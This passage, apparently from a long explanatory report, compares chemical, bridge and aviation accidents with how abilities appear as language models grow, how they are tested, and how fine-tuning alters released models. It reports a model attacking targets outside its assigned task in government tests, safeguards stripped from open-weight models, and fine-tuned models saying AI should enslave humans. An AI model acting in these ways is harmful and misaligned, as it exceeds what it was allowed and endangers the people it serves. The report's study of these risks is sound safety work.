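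The Board concluded that no vent set to open at 400 psi, however large, could have saved the reactor once the solvent reaction had begun. A vent of the existing size set at 75 psi probably would have saved it. The vent would have opened during the intended reaction, and the liquid would have boiled off, carrying away heat and ingredients. Like the fuse in the first section, it would have worked even if nobody at T2 had known about the solvent reaction. But to choose the lower setting, someone had to consider that the intended reaction might get out of control, and T2 had sized the vent for the hydrogen that a normal batch produced. One of T2's consultants had advised a hazard and operability study, in which a team goes through a plant asking what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped. The Board found no evidence that T2 ever did one.

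### Heat and size

The heat a mixture gives off grows with its volume, but the heat that escapes depends on the area of the vessel's walls. T2 could have read this in *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a free leaflet for small companies that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published in 1997.

The reactor holds about 9,300 times as much as the flask. If the two have the same shape, the reactor is about 21 times as wide and 21 times as tall, and its wall area is about 441 times as large. Each litre in the reactor therefore has only about one twenty-first as much wall to lose heat through.

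Practical figures roughly agree with this. In *Why Reactions Run Away*, Etchells puts the heat loss from ordinary laboratory glassware at 3 to 6 watts per kilogram for each degree of temperature difference. A 2,500-litre reactor loses about 0.5, which is 6 to 12 times less. The same-shape rule would predict about 14 times less if the glassware held one litre.

Poorer cooling is especially dangerous because a hotter mixture reacts faster. MAHB, the European Commission's bureau for major industrial accidents, explains that as the temperature rises, heat removal increases linearly but heat production increases exponentially. For example, suppose a mixture gives off 20 watts per kilogram, and that this output doubles with every 10-degree rise. In a flask that loses 5 watts per kilogram for each degree above its surroundings, the mixture settles at 4 degrees above them. If it warms by one more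 degree, it gives off about 1.4 watts per kilogram more but loses 5 more, so it cools back down.

The large reactor removes only 0.24 watts per kilogram for each degree that the jacket is colder than the mixture. An operator can still balance the heat by keeping the jacket 84 degrees colder. But if the mixture then warms by one degree, each kilogram gives off 1.4 watts more and loses only 0.24 watts more, so the mixture keeps getting hotter until the ingredients run out or someone adds cooling. In the flask, small temperature changes die out on their own.

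Engineers can make up for this in several ways, such as putting cooling coils inside the vessel or adding one ingredient slowly so that they can stop if the cooling fails. T2 loaded all its sodium at the start.

### The test that T2 did not run

The effect of size on heat loss explains why T2's reactor needed cooling when the flask didn't, but the explosion was so violent because the sodium reacted with the solvent. That reaction didn't need a large volume, since the laboratory produced it with 50 grams. The chemist missed it because, by his account, his flask never got hotter than 193°C, about six degrees below the temperature at which the Board saw the reaction begin. A large batch that lost its cooling would heat itself past that point.

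T2 could not have predicted from a theory of heat loss that sodium would react violently with diglyme, but it could have used one to decide where to look. Stoessel (2013), in *Process thermal safety*, bases the assessment of a process on a cooling failure. Chemists can measure the heat of the intended reaction, calculate how hot the mixture would get if none of that heat escaped, and then check whether any other reaction could start at those temperatures.

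They do this with an adiabatic calorimeter, an instrument that warms a sample's surroundings to match the sample's temperature, so that very little heat escapes. Heat loss per kilogram is the main thing that changes with size, so a few grams in the instrument behave much like several tons in a reactor. HSE's *Chemical reactor safety*, a February 1991 guidance note for inspectors, already described several commercial calorimeters, including an earlier version of one that the Board used. It also told inspectors that an assessment must cover unwanted side reactions as well as the intended one.

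A company building a chemical plant could also have afforded the test. At the public meeting, Hall said that about six American laboratories sold such tests and that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board had paid about $125,000, a price that included some of the country's leading experts. Afton, the only other American producer of MCMT, told the investigators that it was fully aware of how the material behaved. A 1960 patent that the Board lists among those T2 used also suggests that sodium and diglyme react slightly above T2's normal operating temperature.

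The Board had an easier task than T2 because it was looking for a reaction that had already destroyed the factory. It ran 12 tests. The early ones used open cells, which let some of the liquid evaporate, and they showed the solvent reaction most clearly in mixtures with too much sodium. Only tests in sealed cells showed its full force. HSE had warned in 1991 that no single test provides all the data a company needs. Etchells describes a material that decomposed at 270°C or more in laboratory tests. After an explosion, investigators concluded that it would decompose at 153°C in a full-size plant. A large mass retains heat that would escape unnoticed from a small sample. But even the Board's early tests showed two separate bursts of heat, which should have been enough to make T2 stop and investigate.

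T2's mistake was common. MFG Chemical, a company in Georgia, tried a process in a 30-gallon reactor before making its first 4,000-gallon batch in 2004, and the resulting toxic cloud sent 154 people to hospital. The company had used its tests to seek a high yield and a low cost. Concept Sciences, in Pennsylvania, had built a 10-gallon pilot plant before its first full-size batch exploded in 1999, killing five people. An intermediate-size reactor might therefore not have prevented T2's explosion either, unless someone had used it to look for hazards.

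Many companies do not look for such hazards. When HSE inspectors collected data on 94 reaction vessels at 82 British factories, fewer than half of the companies had clearly assessed the hazards of their reactions, though some may have done so without keeping a record. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board blames education in part, since only 11 per cent of the American chemical engineering departments in a 2006 survey required a course in process safety. The main federal rule on process safety did not require T2 to analyse its hazards, because it covered only processes that used certain listed chemicals or enough flammable liquid. None of T2's chemicals was on the list, and the mixture in the first step did not meet the legal definition of flammable.

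### Tacoma Narrows

The theory and the test both existed at T2, but the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State lacked the theory they needed. The bridge opened in July 1940 with a main span of 2,800 feet, the third longest in the world, and collapsed that November. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, had made the deck thin because he relied on a theory that the weight of a long span helps to steady it. The girders were eight feet deep, or 1/350 of the span.

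The theory was right about traffic and a steady sideways wind, and the designers expected the bridge to survive winds of over 100 mph. But the theory left out how a moving deck changes the force of the wind on it. On 7 November, in a wind of about 42 mph, the deck began to twist, and each twist let the wind add to the next one until the deck broke up. The collapse killed a dog but no people.

Aircraft designers already knew this process in wings and called it flutter, but bridge designers had not applied the idea to decks. Doing their usual calculations more carefully would still have led them to conclude that the bridge was safe. In the terms of the first section, the third condition had failed in kind, at least for the methods bridge designers were using.

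Bridge engineers recovered fairly quickly from the Tacoma Narrows collapse because they could borrow from aeronautics. F. B. Farquharson, an engineer at the University of Washington, had been studying the bridge with models because its deck had rippled in light winds from the start. He proposed changes to the girders only days before it fell. Engineers later tested a model of the replacement, which opened in 1950, in a wind tunnel. Such a test requires knowing which quantities to keep the same. During each five-second twist of the old deck, the wind travelled about 300 feet, or nearly eight times the width of the deck. A model a fiftieth of the size has to keep that ratio, among others, just as the calorimeter has to match the heat loss of a large reactor.

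For T2, the third condition was harder to meet in the factory than in the flask, but existing methods could have met it, so the difference was one of degree. In both cases, the remedy was a theory of which quantities change with size and a test under large-scale conditions that could reveal something unexpected. AI developers sometimes find that a larger model has abilities that smaller ones lacked. The question is whether they know which quantities to watch as a model grows and have a test that would reveal a dangerous ability before someone uses it.

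## Abilities that appear as language models grow

A company planning a larger language model is in a position similar to T2's. It knows how its smaller models behave and wants to know what one ten times the size will do. It can predict fairly well how accurately the new model will guess the next word of a text, but researchers disagree about how much that helps predict particular abilities, including ones that could hurt people.

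### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and they measure its errors by its loss. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it 90 per cent has a loss of 0.11.

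Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. When the models had plenty of text to learn from, their loss closely followed the formula

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. For 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, as if the model typically gave the right token a probability of 10 per cent. For 175 billion, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, it gives 1.60, or 20 per cent. The loss also falls smoothly with the amount of computation, but so slowly that halving it takes about a million times as much. The design of the network matters much less. One with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

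Scaling laws let companies use cheap training runs to plan expensive ones. But a scaling law is a curve that researchers fitted to measurements, not a rule derived from theory. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) is one attempt to explain the curve, and it describes the underlying reason for the power law as still unclear. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of it. The loss that the curve predicts is also an average over every kind of text, so a fall from 2.30 to 1.60 does not show whether the model has learned to add or to find flaws in software.

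### Jumps at particular sizes

To find out what larger models could do, 450 researchers put together BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. It calls them emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted them. GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters, and it needed 175 billion for four or five digits. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion to do much the same arithmetic as the 13-billion version of GPT-3. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models of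 about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

Even a model's developers could be wrong about what increasing its size would do. One test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's later model PaLM, which had broadly the same design and 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

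Wei and colleagues noted that a smaller model trained on better data might acquire the same ability, so they did not claim that each ability has a fixed size threshold. They also saw that the scoring might explain part of the sudden improvement. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss improved as models grew while the score was still close to random guessing, but they could not predict from the loss when the score would jump.

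### How a metric can produce a jump

In 2023, three Stanford computer scientists, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is L tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p to the power L. For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

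| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement down the table, while counting only fully correct answers would show almost none and then a sudden jump. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not really true, but it matched the pattern of the published jumps well.

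Small tests make the leap look sharper. A model with p = 0.60 would get a perfect 20-token answer about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability. Large gaps in size between the models tested have a similar effect. The versions of GPT-3 available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement between 6.7 and 175 billion would look sudden.

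Multiple-choice tests can also produce jumps, because a model gets credit for a question only if it ranks the right option highest. Suppose it gives the right option a probability of 32 per cent and a wrong one 34 per cent. Shifting two percentage points from the wrong option to the right one would earn it full marks instead of zero. If many questions are this close, similar small shifts would make the overall score jump.

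Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, and even the smallest model beat chance when they asked enough questions. They also found that over 92 per cent of the jumps reported on BIG-bench appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. In image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported jumps, they produced some by scoring strictly enough.

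*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* claimed that some reported emergent abilities were artefacts, not that such abilities never happen. Stanford HAI's article for general readers, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, went further, saying that the paper could perhaps end the worry that a bigger model might suddenly do something unpredictable.

For many harms the strict score is the right one, so this conclusion is too comforting. A thief who knows three digits of a four-digit code still can't open the safe, and most attacks on a computer fail if one essential command is wrong. If a model's chance of getting such an attack right rises from 1 per cent to 82 per cent, the danger has increased sharply, however smoothly the accuracy on each token rose. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a way to predict the jump by measuring the steps separately, but someone has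 to know in advance which attack to break into steps.

### What later research found

Research since 2023 has confirmed part of the argument and limited the rest. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used MMLU and C-Eval, another set of multiple-choice exams, to test copies of models saved at intervals during training. It measured accuracy and two scores that can register gradual improvement, one of them the probability that the model gave to the right answer. On all three measures, performance began to improve markedly only once the model's loss fell below a certain level.

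Other transitions occur within a single training run. According to the 2025 survey *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Olsson and colleagues measured how much 34 models use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. In every model with more than one layer, this ability rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 on their scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and leaves open which ones reflect a real change inside the model.

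One possible explanation is that a task needs several skills, which a model learns one at a time. A model that can read a table and multiply but can't yet convert currencies will get every invoice in euros wrong. Once it learns to convert them, it will get most of those invoices right. Schaeffer and colleagues call a theory of this sort, by Michaud and colleagues, a very interesting hypothesis that needs more study.

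Predicting how well a language model will do on actual tasks is still hard. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports no consensus on how to do it, although the laws for loss are well established. Performance on a task can even get worse for a while as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that prediction remains difficult even with carefully chosen metrics. However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, directly from the amount of training computation. Such a formula may work well for existing benchmarks, but it can't be fitted to a task that nobody has tested.

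Size has also become a less useful guide to a model's abilities, because developers now improve models in other ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that further training after the main run can raise scores substantially without increasing the main run's computation. T2's owners knew that their reactor was 9,300 times as big as the flask, but the maker of a new language model may be changing its size, data and later training all at once.

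### Smooth averages and single tests

In a 2024 study of BIG-bench scores, David Owen could predict models' average performance across many tasks but not their performance on individual tasks, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025).

The best-known average across benchmarks is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It covers more than 40 benchmarks, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Epoch AI's data insight of September 2026 reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Someone who extended the earlier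 trend would have expected about 8 points a year.

Scores on a single test can rise much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score when the test came out in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7 per cent with its standard harness, the software that passes moves and information between the game and the model. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30 per cent in July, so the rise took several months, but the index's rise of 16 points a year gave no reason to expect it.

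An average score can rise steadily even if the score on each test jumps. Suppose there are 40 tests, and models go from 0 to 100 per cent on each almost at once. If models master ten tests a year, spread evenly, the average rises by 25 points a year in nearly a straight line. A forecaster could use that line to predict that models will master about ten more tests next year, but not which ten. Epoch's index is more complicated than a plain average, but it hides the results of individual tests in much the same way.

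Experts who tried to forecast particular scores mostly guessed too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave 2.3 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters can partly correct a consistent underestimate by raising their forecasts. This would improve their estimates of the general pace, but it wouldn't help them predict which ability comes next.

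### Cyber attacks

Some decisions require knowing only how fast AI abilities are growing overall. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task the best models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling every 4.2 months. The estimate used measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. At that rate, the length would grow about sevenfold in a year. A hospital that takes two months to install security updates can conclude from this alone that it should install them faster, without knowing which model will attack it or how.

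A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs to know more than its score on a general index of ability. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the general public, and the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) attributed the company's new caution to the model's skill at hacking. Anthropic could not have identified that skill from a general index, which might rise by the same amount for a model that had improved mostly at chemistry. The maker of a pump controller also cannot use a general index to learn whether models can find flaws in its own unusual software. In biology, a model might score well on every exam but lack the laboratory know-how that a poisoner needs, or have that know-how and score poorly.

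The formula for perfect answers could be used to forecast a specific attack. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps, a model gets 90 per cent of them right, and the error rate halves every year. The chance of completing the attack would be about 1 in 38,000 now, 0.6 per cent after one year, 8 per cent after two and 28 per cent after three. Testers could warn the pump maker well in advance if they timed and scored each step, whereas recording only completed attacks would show them nothing for a year or more.

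Real attacks would succeed more or less often than the formula predicts. A model that notices its mistakes and tries again will do better. A model that can't do one of the 100 steps will fail every time, even if it does the other 99 perfectly, and then succeed almost at once when it learns that step. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as the testers' knowledge of the hardest step.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's exchange with Thompson

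A few weeks after his article on Mythos, Thompson made the strongest use of emergence in the dispute over normal technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised "AI as Normal Technology" as one of the wisest pieces he had read on AI. He accepted much of its economic argument, noting that unemployment was still under 5 per cent and that wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But he also raised the possibility that AI systems will build better AI systems. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

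Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to them, Thompson argues that AI is abnormal even among general-purpose technologies because its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

They say little about whether he is right about emergence, but they argue that the remedy doesn't follow. They call an intervention extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Keeping dangerous AI from spreading would eventually require all three, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to keep an ability scarce would have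 to license models and restrict open ones, then do it again for the next technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks, whatever their source. They cite fuzzers, programs that feed software many odd inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than any person could, and anybody can download them, yet they have mainly helped defenders. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help against a poisoner whether or not the poisoner used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any of this to happen by default, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk.

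Resilience is a good answer to part of Thompson's worry, because it works like the fuse in the first section. A hospital with offline backups can recover from an attack that nobody predicted. But people have to know which kinds of harm to prepare for, and backups don't help against a kind that nobody expected. The fuzzer example is also weaker than it looks. A fuzzer finds a crash, but a skilled person must still turn the crash into a working attack, choose a target and carry it out. When a model can do those steps as well, the shortage of skilled attackers no longer protects anyone.

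The two sides are closer on testing than on regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary evaluation before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare if governments do it well. To use that time, defenders must know what the new model can do. If freely available models catch up within months, testers who find an ability in a leading model also learn what everyone will soon have. Resilience therefore depends on finding new abilities early, and Thompson thinks this part of the problem makes AI abnormal.

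Some of the disagreement comes from the word "emergence." CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains that in the study of complex systems, the word describes systems that people can't explain just by looking at their parts. Narayanan and Kapoor use it this way in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and point out that the social effects of cars and social media were also emergent. They add that chatbots' tendency to flatter users, and the harm this did to some of them, surprised most observers, while the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections has not materialised. But early car engineers knew fairly well what a car could do, and the surprises came from how people used it. Developers of a language model can also be surprised by the model itself, as Midgley was by CFCs.

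### Whether AI developers have a theory and a test

T2 could have used a theory of heat loss and a calorimeter to find its hazard in a small sample. AI developers have a partial equivalent of the theory, because they can use a scaling law to predict the loss that a larger model will reach, much as a chemist can calculate how hot a reactor will get if its cooling fails. Some abilities have also been found to appear below a certain loss, similar to the way the sodium at T2 began to react with the solvent at 199°C. But while chemists can heat a small sample to that temperature, nobody can bring a small language model to a large model's loss without, in effect, training the large model.

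As substitutes, developers can ask a small model enough questions to catch rare successes, give credit for partial ones, or train it further on the task in question. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes attempts to forecast abilities from fine-tuning and from scores on related tasks. All of these methods require someone to name the ability first. The calorimeter can detect hazards no one has thought of, because nearly every dangerous reaction gives off heat or gas. A chemist who has never considered that sodium might attack diglyme will still see the temperature rise sharply. Abilities share no common sign like heat, and they have no equivalent of a dose.

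The developer's main advantage over T2 is that it can usually test the full-size product before anyone uses it. A new model on a company's own servers does no harm just by being good at hacking, although OpenAI's agents did damage during a test in July 2026. The closest equivalent to a calorimeter test is an open-ended trial, in which testers give a model a job in a simulated network and watch everything it does. The UK's AI Security Institute ran such trials on a version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

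Even tests of a full-size model miss abilities that depend on how people use it. Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3, that the model reasoned better when told to think step by step. Wei and colleagues included this finding in their list. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in view. The model's trained parameters were the same in both cases. Testers should therefore treat a score as the minimum a model can do.

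The third condition holds for an ability that someone has named and can measure step by step, though meeting it takes more effort than in chemistry. It fails for abilities that nobody has thought to look for, and existing methods don't fix that. Like the designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, developers could do their scaling calculations more carefully and still miss the danger. Testing finished models makes up for much of this, provided that developers are willing to withhold a model when the result is bad and to retest it when someone finds a better way to use it.

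## Swissair Flight 111 and fine-tuned models: changes made after approval

The fourth condition is that the system in use is the one that was assessed, so testing a finished model protects people only if they use that same model. Airlines also alter aircraft after regulators have approved them, under detailed rules. In 1998, Swissair Flight 111 crashed after a fire that may have started in the wiring of an entertainment system that a contractor had added. Even if the fire started elsewhere, the system had been approved with a serious design fault.

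### The entertainment system

On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111, a McDonnell Douglas MD-11, left New York for Geneva with 229 people on board. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the pilots smelled something odd about 53 minutes into the flight. They saw a little smoke, blamed the air conditioning, and headed for Halifax while a fire they could not see spread above the ceiling. Thirteen minutes after the first smell, the aircraft's systems began to fail one after another. About seven minutes later, it hit the sea near Peggy's Cove, Nova Scotia, killing everyone on board.

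The pilots could not have saved the aircraft by hurrying. The investigators calculated that if the pilots had begun an emergency descent at the first radio call, the aircraft would have reached the runway at 1:27 a.m. Greenwich time at the earliest, three minutes after its systems started to fail.

Swissair had recently added an in-flight entertainment network to its MD-11s. The aircraft's original designers had put non-essential cabin equipment on electrical supply lines called cabin buses, which pilots could cut off with one switch. Turning off this switch was the first step on Swissair's checklist for smoke of unknown origin, because it helped pilots tell whether the smoke came from something in the cabin.

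The entertainment system's designers had planned to use the cabin buses too. But the buses could not supply enough power for the 257 seats in the original plan, so the designers connected most of the system to another supply, which the switch did not control. This was like wiring a new oven to the upstairs circuit by mistake, so that a householder who smelled burning and switched off the kitchen circuit would leave the oven on.

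The designers could have added a relay that cut the system's power whenever the pilots used the switch, or explained in the flight manual how to turn the system off. They did neither, and nobody noticed the fault until after the crash.

### What the investigators could establish

Investigators recovered about 98 per cent of the aircraft by weight and rebuilt parts of the front section, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*. They concluded that the fire most likely started with an electric arc (a spark that jumps from a damaged wire) above the ceiling near the cockpit's rear wall.

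Investigators found arc damage on 20 pieces of cable and wire, eight of them from the entertainment system. Fire damage could explain most of the arcs on those eight, but not the one on a power cable that had run through the area where the fire probably began. The Board concluded that this arc was probably associated with the start of the fire, but could not say whether it came first. At least one other wire was probably involved, and it could have belonged to the entertainment system or to the original aircraft. The investigators also could not tell what had damaged the cable. It might have rubbed against the structure, or a metal shaving might have cut it.

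Investigators found no link between the choice of power supply and the fire. The pilots turned off the cabin switch 13 minutes after the first smell, when the fire was already well established.

The arc became a disaster because it could ignite the insulation blankets lining the aircraft, many of which had covers of thin metallised plastic. Regulators had accepted the material because it passed a Bunsen burner test, which required a sample to stop burning within a set time and burn no more than a set length. When investigators tested it with an arc instead, the cover caught fire easily. The circuit breakers did not help because they respond to current that stays too high for too long, and these arcs fell outside the range they could detect. The fuse described in the first section would not have detected them either, for the same reason.

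The flammable insulation was part of the aircraft's original, approved design, and an arc in one of the aircraft's original wires could have started the same fire. Flight 111 therefore does not prove that a modification destroyed an approved aircraft. It is better evidence of how the approval of a modification can go wrong, because the power supply fault was real even if it did not affect the outcome.

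### How aviation approves a change

A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. American rules sort later changes by their effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and is fairly simple to approve. For a major change, a company that does not hold the original certificate needs a supplemental type certificate and has to show that the altered aircraft still meets the rules. A change that would require checking nearly the whole design again needs a new type certificate. Mechanics record each major alteration in that aircraft's records.

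The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, could not check every such change itself, so it authorised companies to do much of the work. Swissair hired Interactive Flight Technologies to provide the entertainment system. That company hired Hollingsead International, which hired Santa Barbara Aerospace, one of the FAA's authorised companies, to certify the design. The FAA would normally have expected Santa Barbara Aerospace to run the project, but the company relied largely on Hollingsead's reputation and documents. Santa Barbara Aerospace's letter to the FAA describing the project appeared to reflect the original plan for the power supply, and the company did not amend the letter when the plan changed.

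The safety analysis also did not have to consider whether the entertainment system could interfere with an emergency procedure while it was working perfectly. The FAA's rule concentrated on what would happen if a system failed. The companies had classed this one as "non-essential, non-required", and its failure meant little more than blank screens, so a brief analysis was enough. An FAA survey later found that in about 10 per cent of similar entertainment systems, pilots could not cut the power without also affecting essential systems.

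The response was fairly quick once the investigators had found the fault. Swissair disconnected the system in its MD-11s and Boeing 747s on 29 October 1998, eight weeks after the crash, and the Swiss regulator cancelled its approval two weeks later. The FAA prohibited use of the certificate in 1999 and issued 18 legally binding airworthiness directives to correct other entertainment systems. In new guidance, it told its staff and authorised companies that pilots need a way to cut power to such a system without relying on circuit breakers alone. It also told them not to connect these systems to a power supply that feeds equipment necessary for safe flight.

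The FAA ordered airlines to remove the metallised blankets in 2000. It also developed a stricter fire test, which about two thirds of the in-use insulation materials it sampled failed. But regulators did not plan to remove the other failing materials from existing aircraft, and the Board expected them to remain in thousands of aircraft for decades. Even when every aircraft with a known weakness can be found, there may be nobody willing to pay for the repairs.

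### Substantial modification in European law

Most products have no type certificate, and it is unrealistic to expect a regulator to approve every change to a lawnmower. European law instead holds some of those who modify a product responsible as if they had made it.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. The change can be physical or digital, but it must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. It must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk enough that the machine needs, for example, a new guard that requires a change to its safety controls. Suppose a bakery fits a much stronger motor to a dough mixer, and the bowl now needs a guard that stops the motor when someone opens it. The bakery takes on the manufacturer's duties for the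 mixer. It would not if it had replaced a worn motor with an identical one.

The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products, including software. It will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Where safety law already defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a change counts as substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. A company that fits larger batteries to used electric bicycles and resells them could be liable as a manufacturer if a battery catches fire. It can escape liability if it proves that the defect was in a part it did not affect, such as the original brakes.

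Neither law's test depends on how much work the modifier did. Cutting a single wire can be a substantial modification if it disables a safety stop, while a complete repaint usually is not.

### How long safeguards last in open-weight models

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, by its developer or by someone else. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters to teach it the house style. People can fine-tune some models through the developer's website, and they can fine-tune an open-weight model on any sufficiently powerful computer without telling anyone.

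Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove. It also says that the risks spread internationally and irreversibly once a developer publishes the weights, and that the best open models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

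Some developers have tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, not just refuse to share it. In 2025, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested leading methods for this and reported that 16 steps of fine-tuning, a tiny amount of training, could undo them. Most of the seemingly forgotten knowledge was still in the model.

Leaving the knowledge out of the original training data works better. Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained without text on biological threats resisted fine-tuning on as much as 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, and a filter works only on subjects the developer has thought to exclude. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also call filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove,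 but Casper was one of their lead writers, so this is not quite independent support.

Still, not every altered model is dangerous. Removing a model's refusals exposes only the capabilities it already has. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The result was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. However, OpenAI tested only one model, which it wanted to release, and newer open models contain more knowledge.

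### Emergent misalignment

People who remove a safeguard intend that change, but in February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a modification can also have wide effects that nobody intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or people.

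Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for how well they fitted human values and whether they made sense. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others recommended dangerous things to a bored user. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

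The researchers chose the eight questions themselves, so 20 per cent probably overstates how common such answers would be. On a wider set of 48 questions, which they also wrote and committed to in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. That is still high for a change that was supposed to affect only code.

The team trained ten models on the flawed code, and six for each of three comparisons, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation. The comparisons help to show what caused the change:

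| Training examples | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, with no warning to the user | About 20% |
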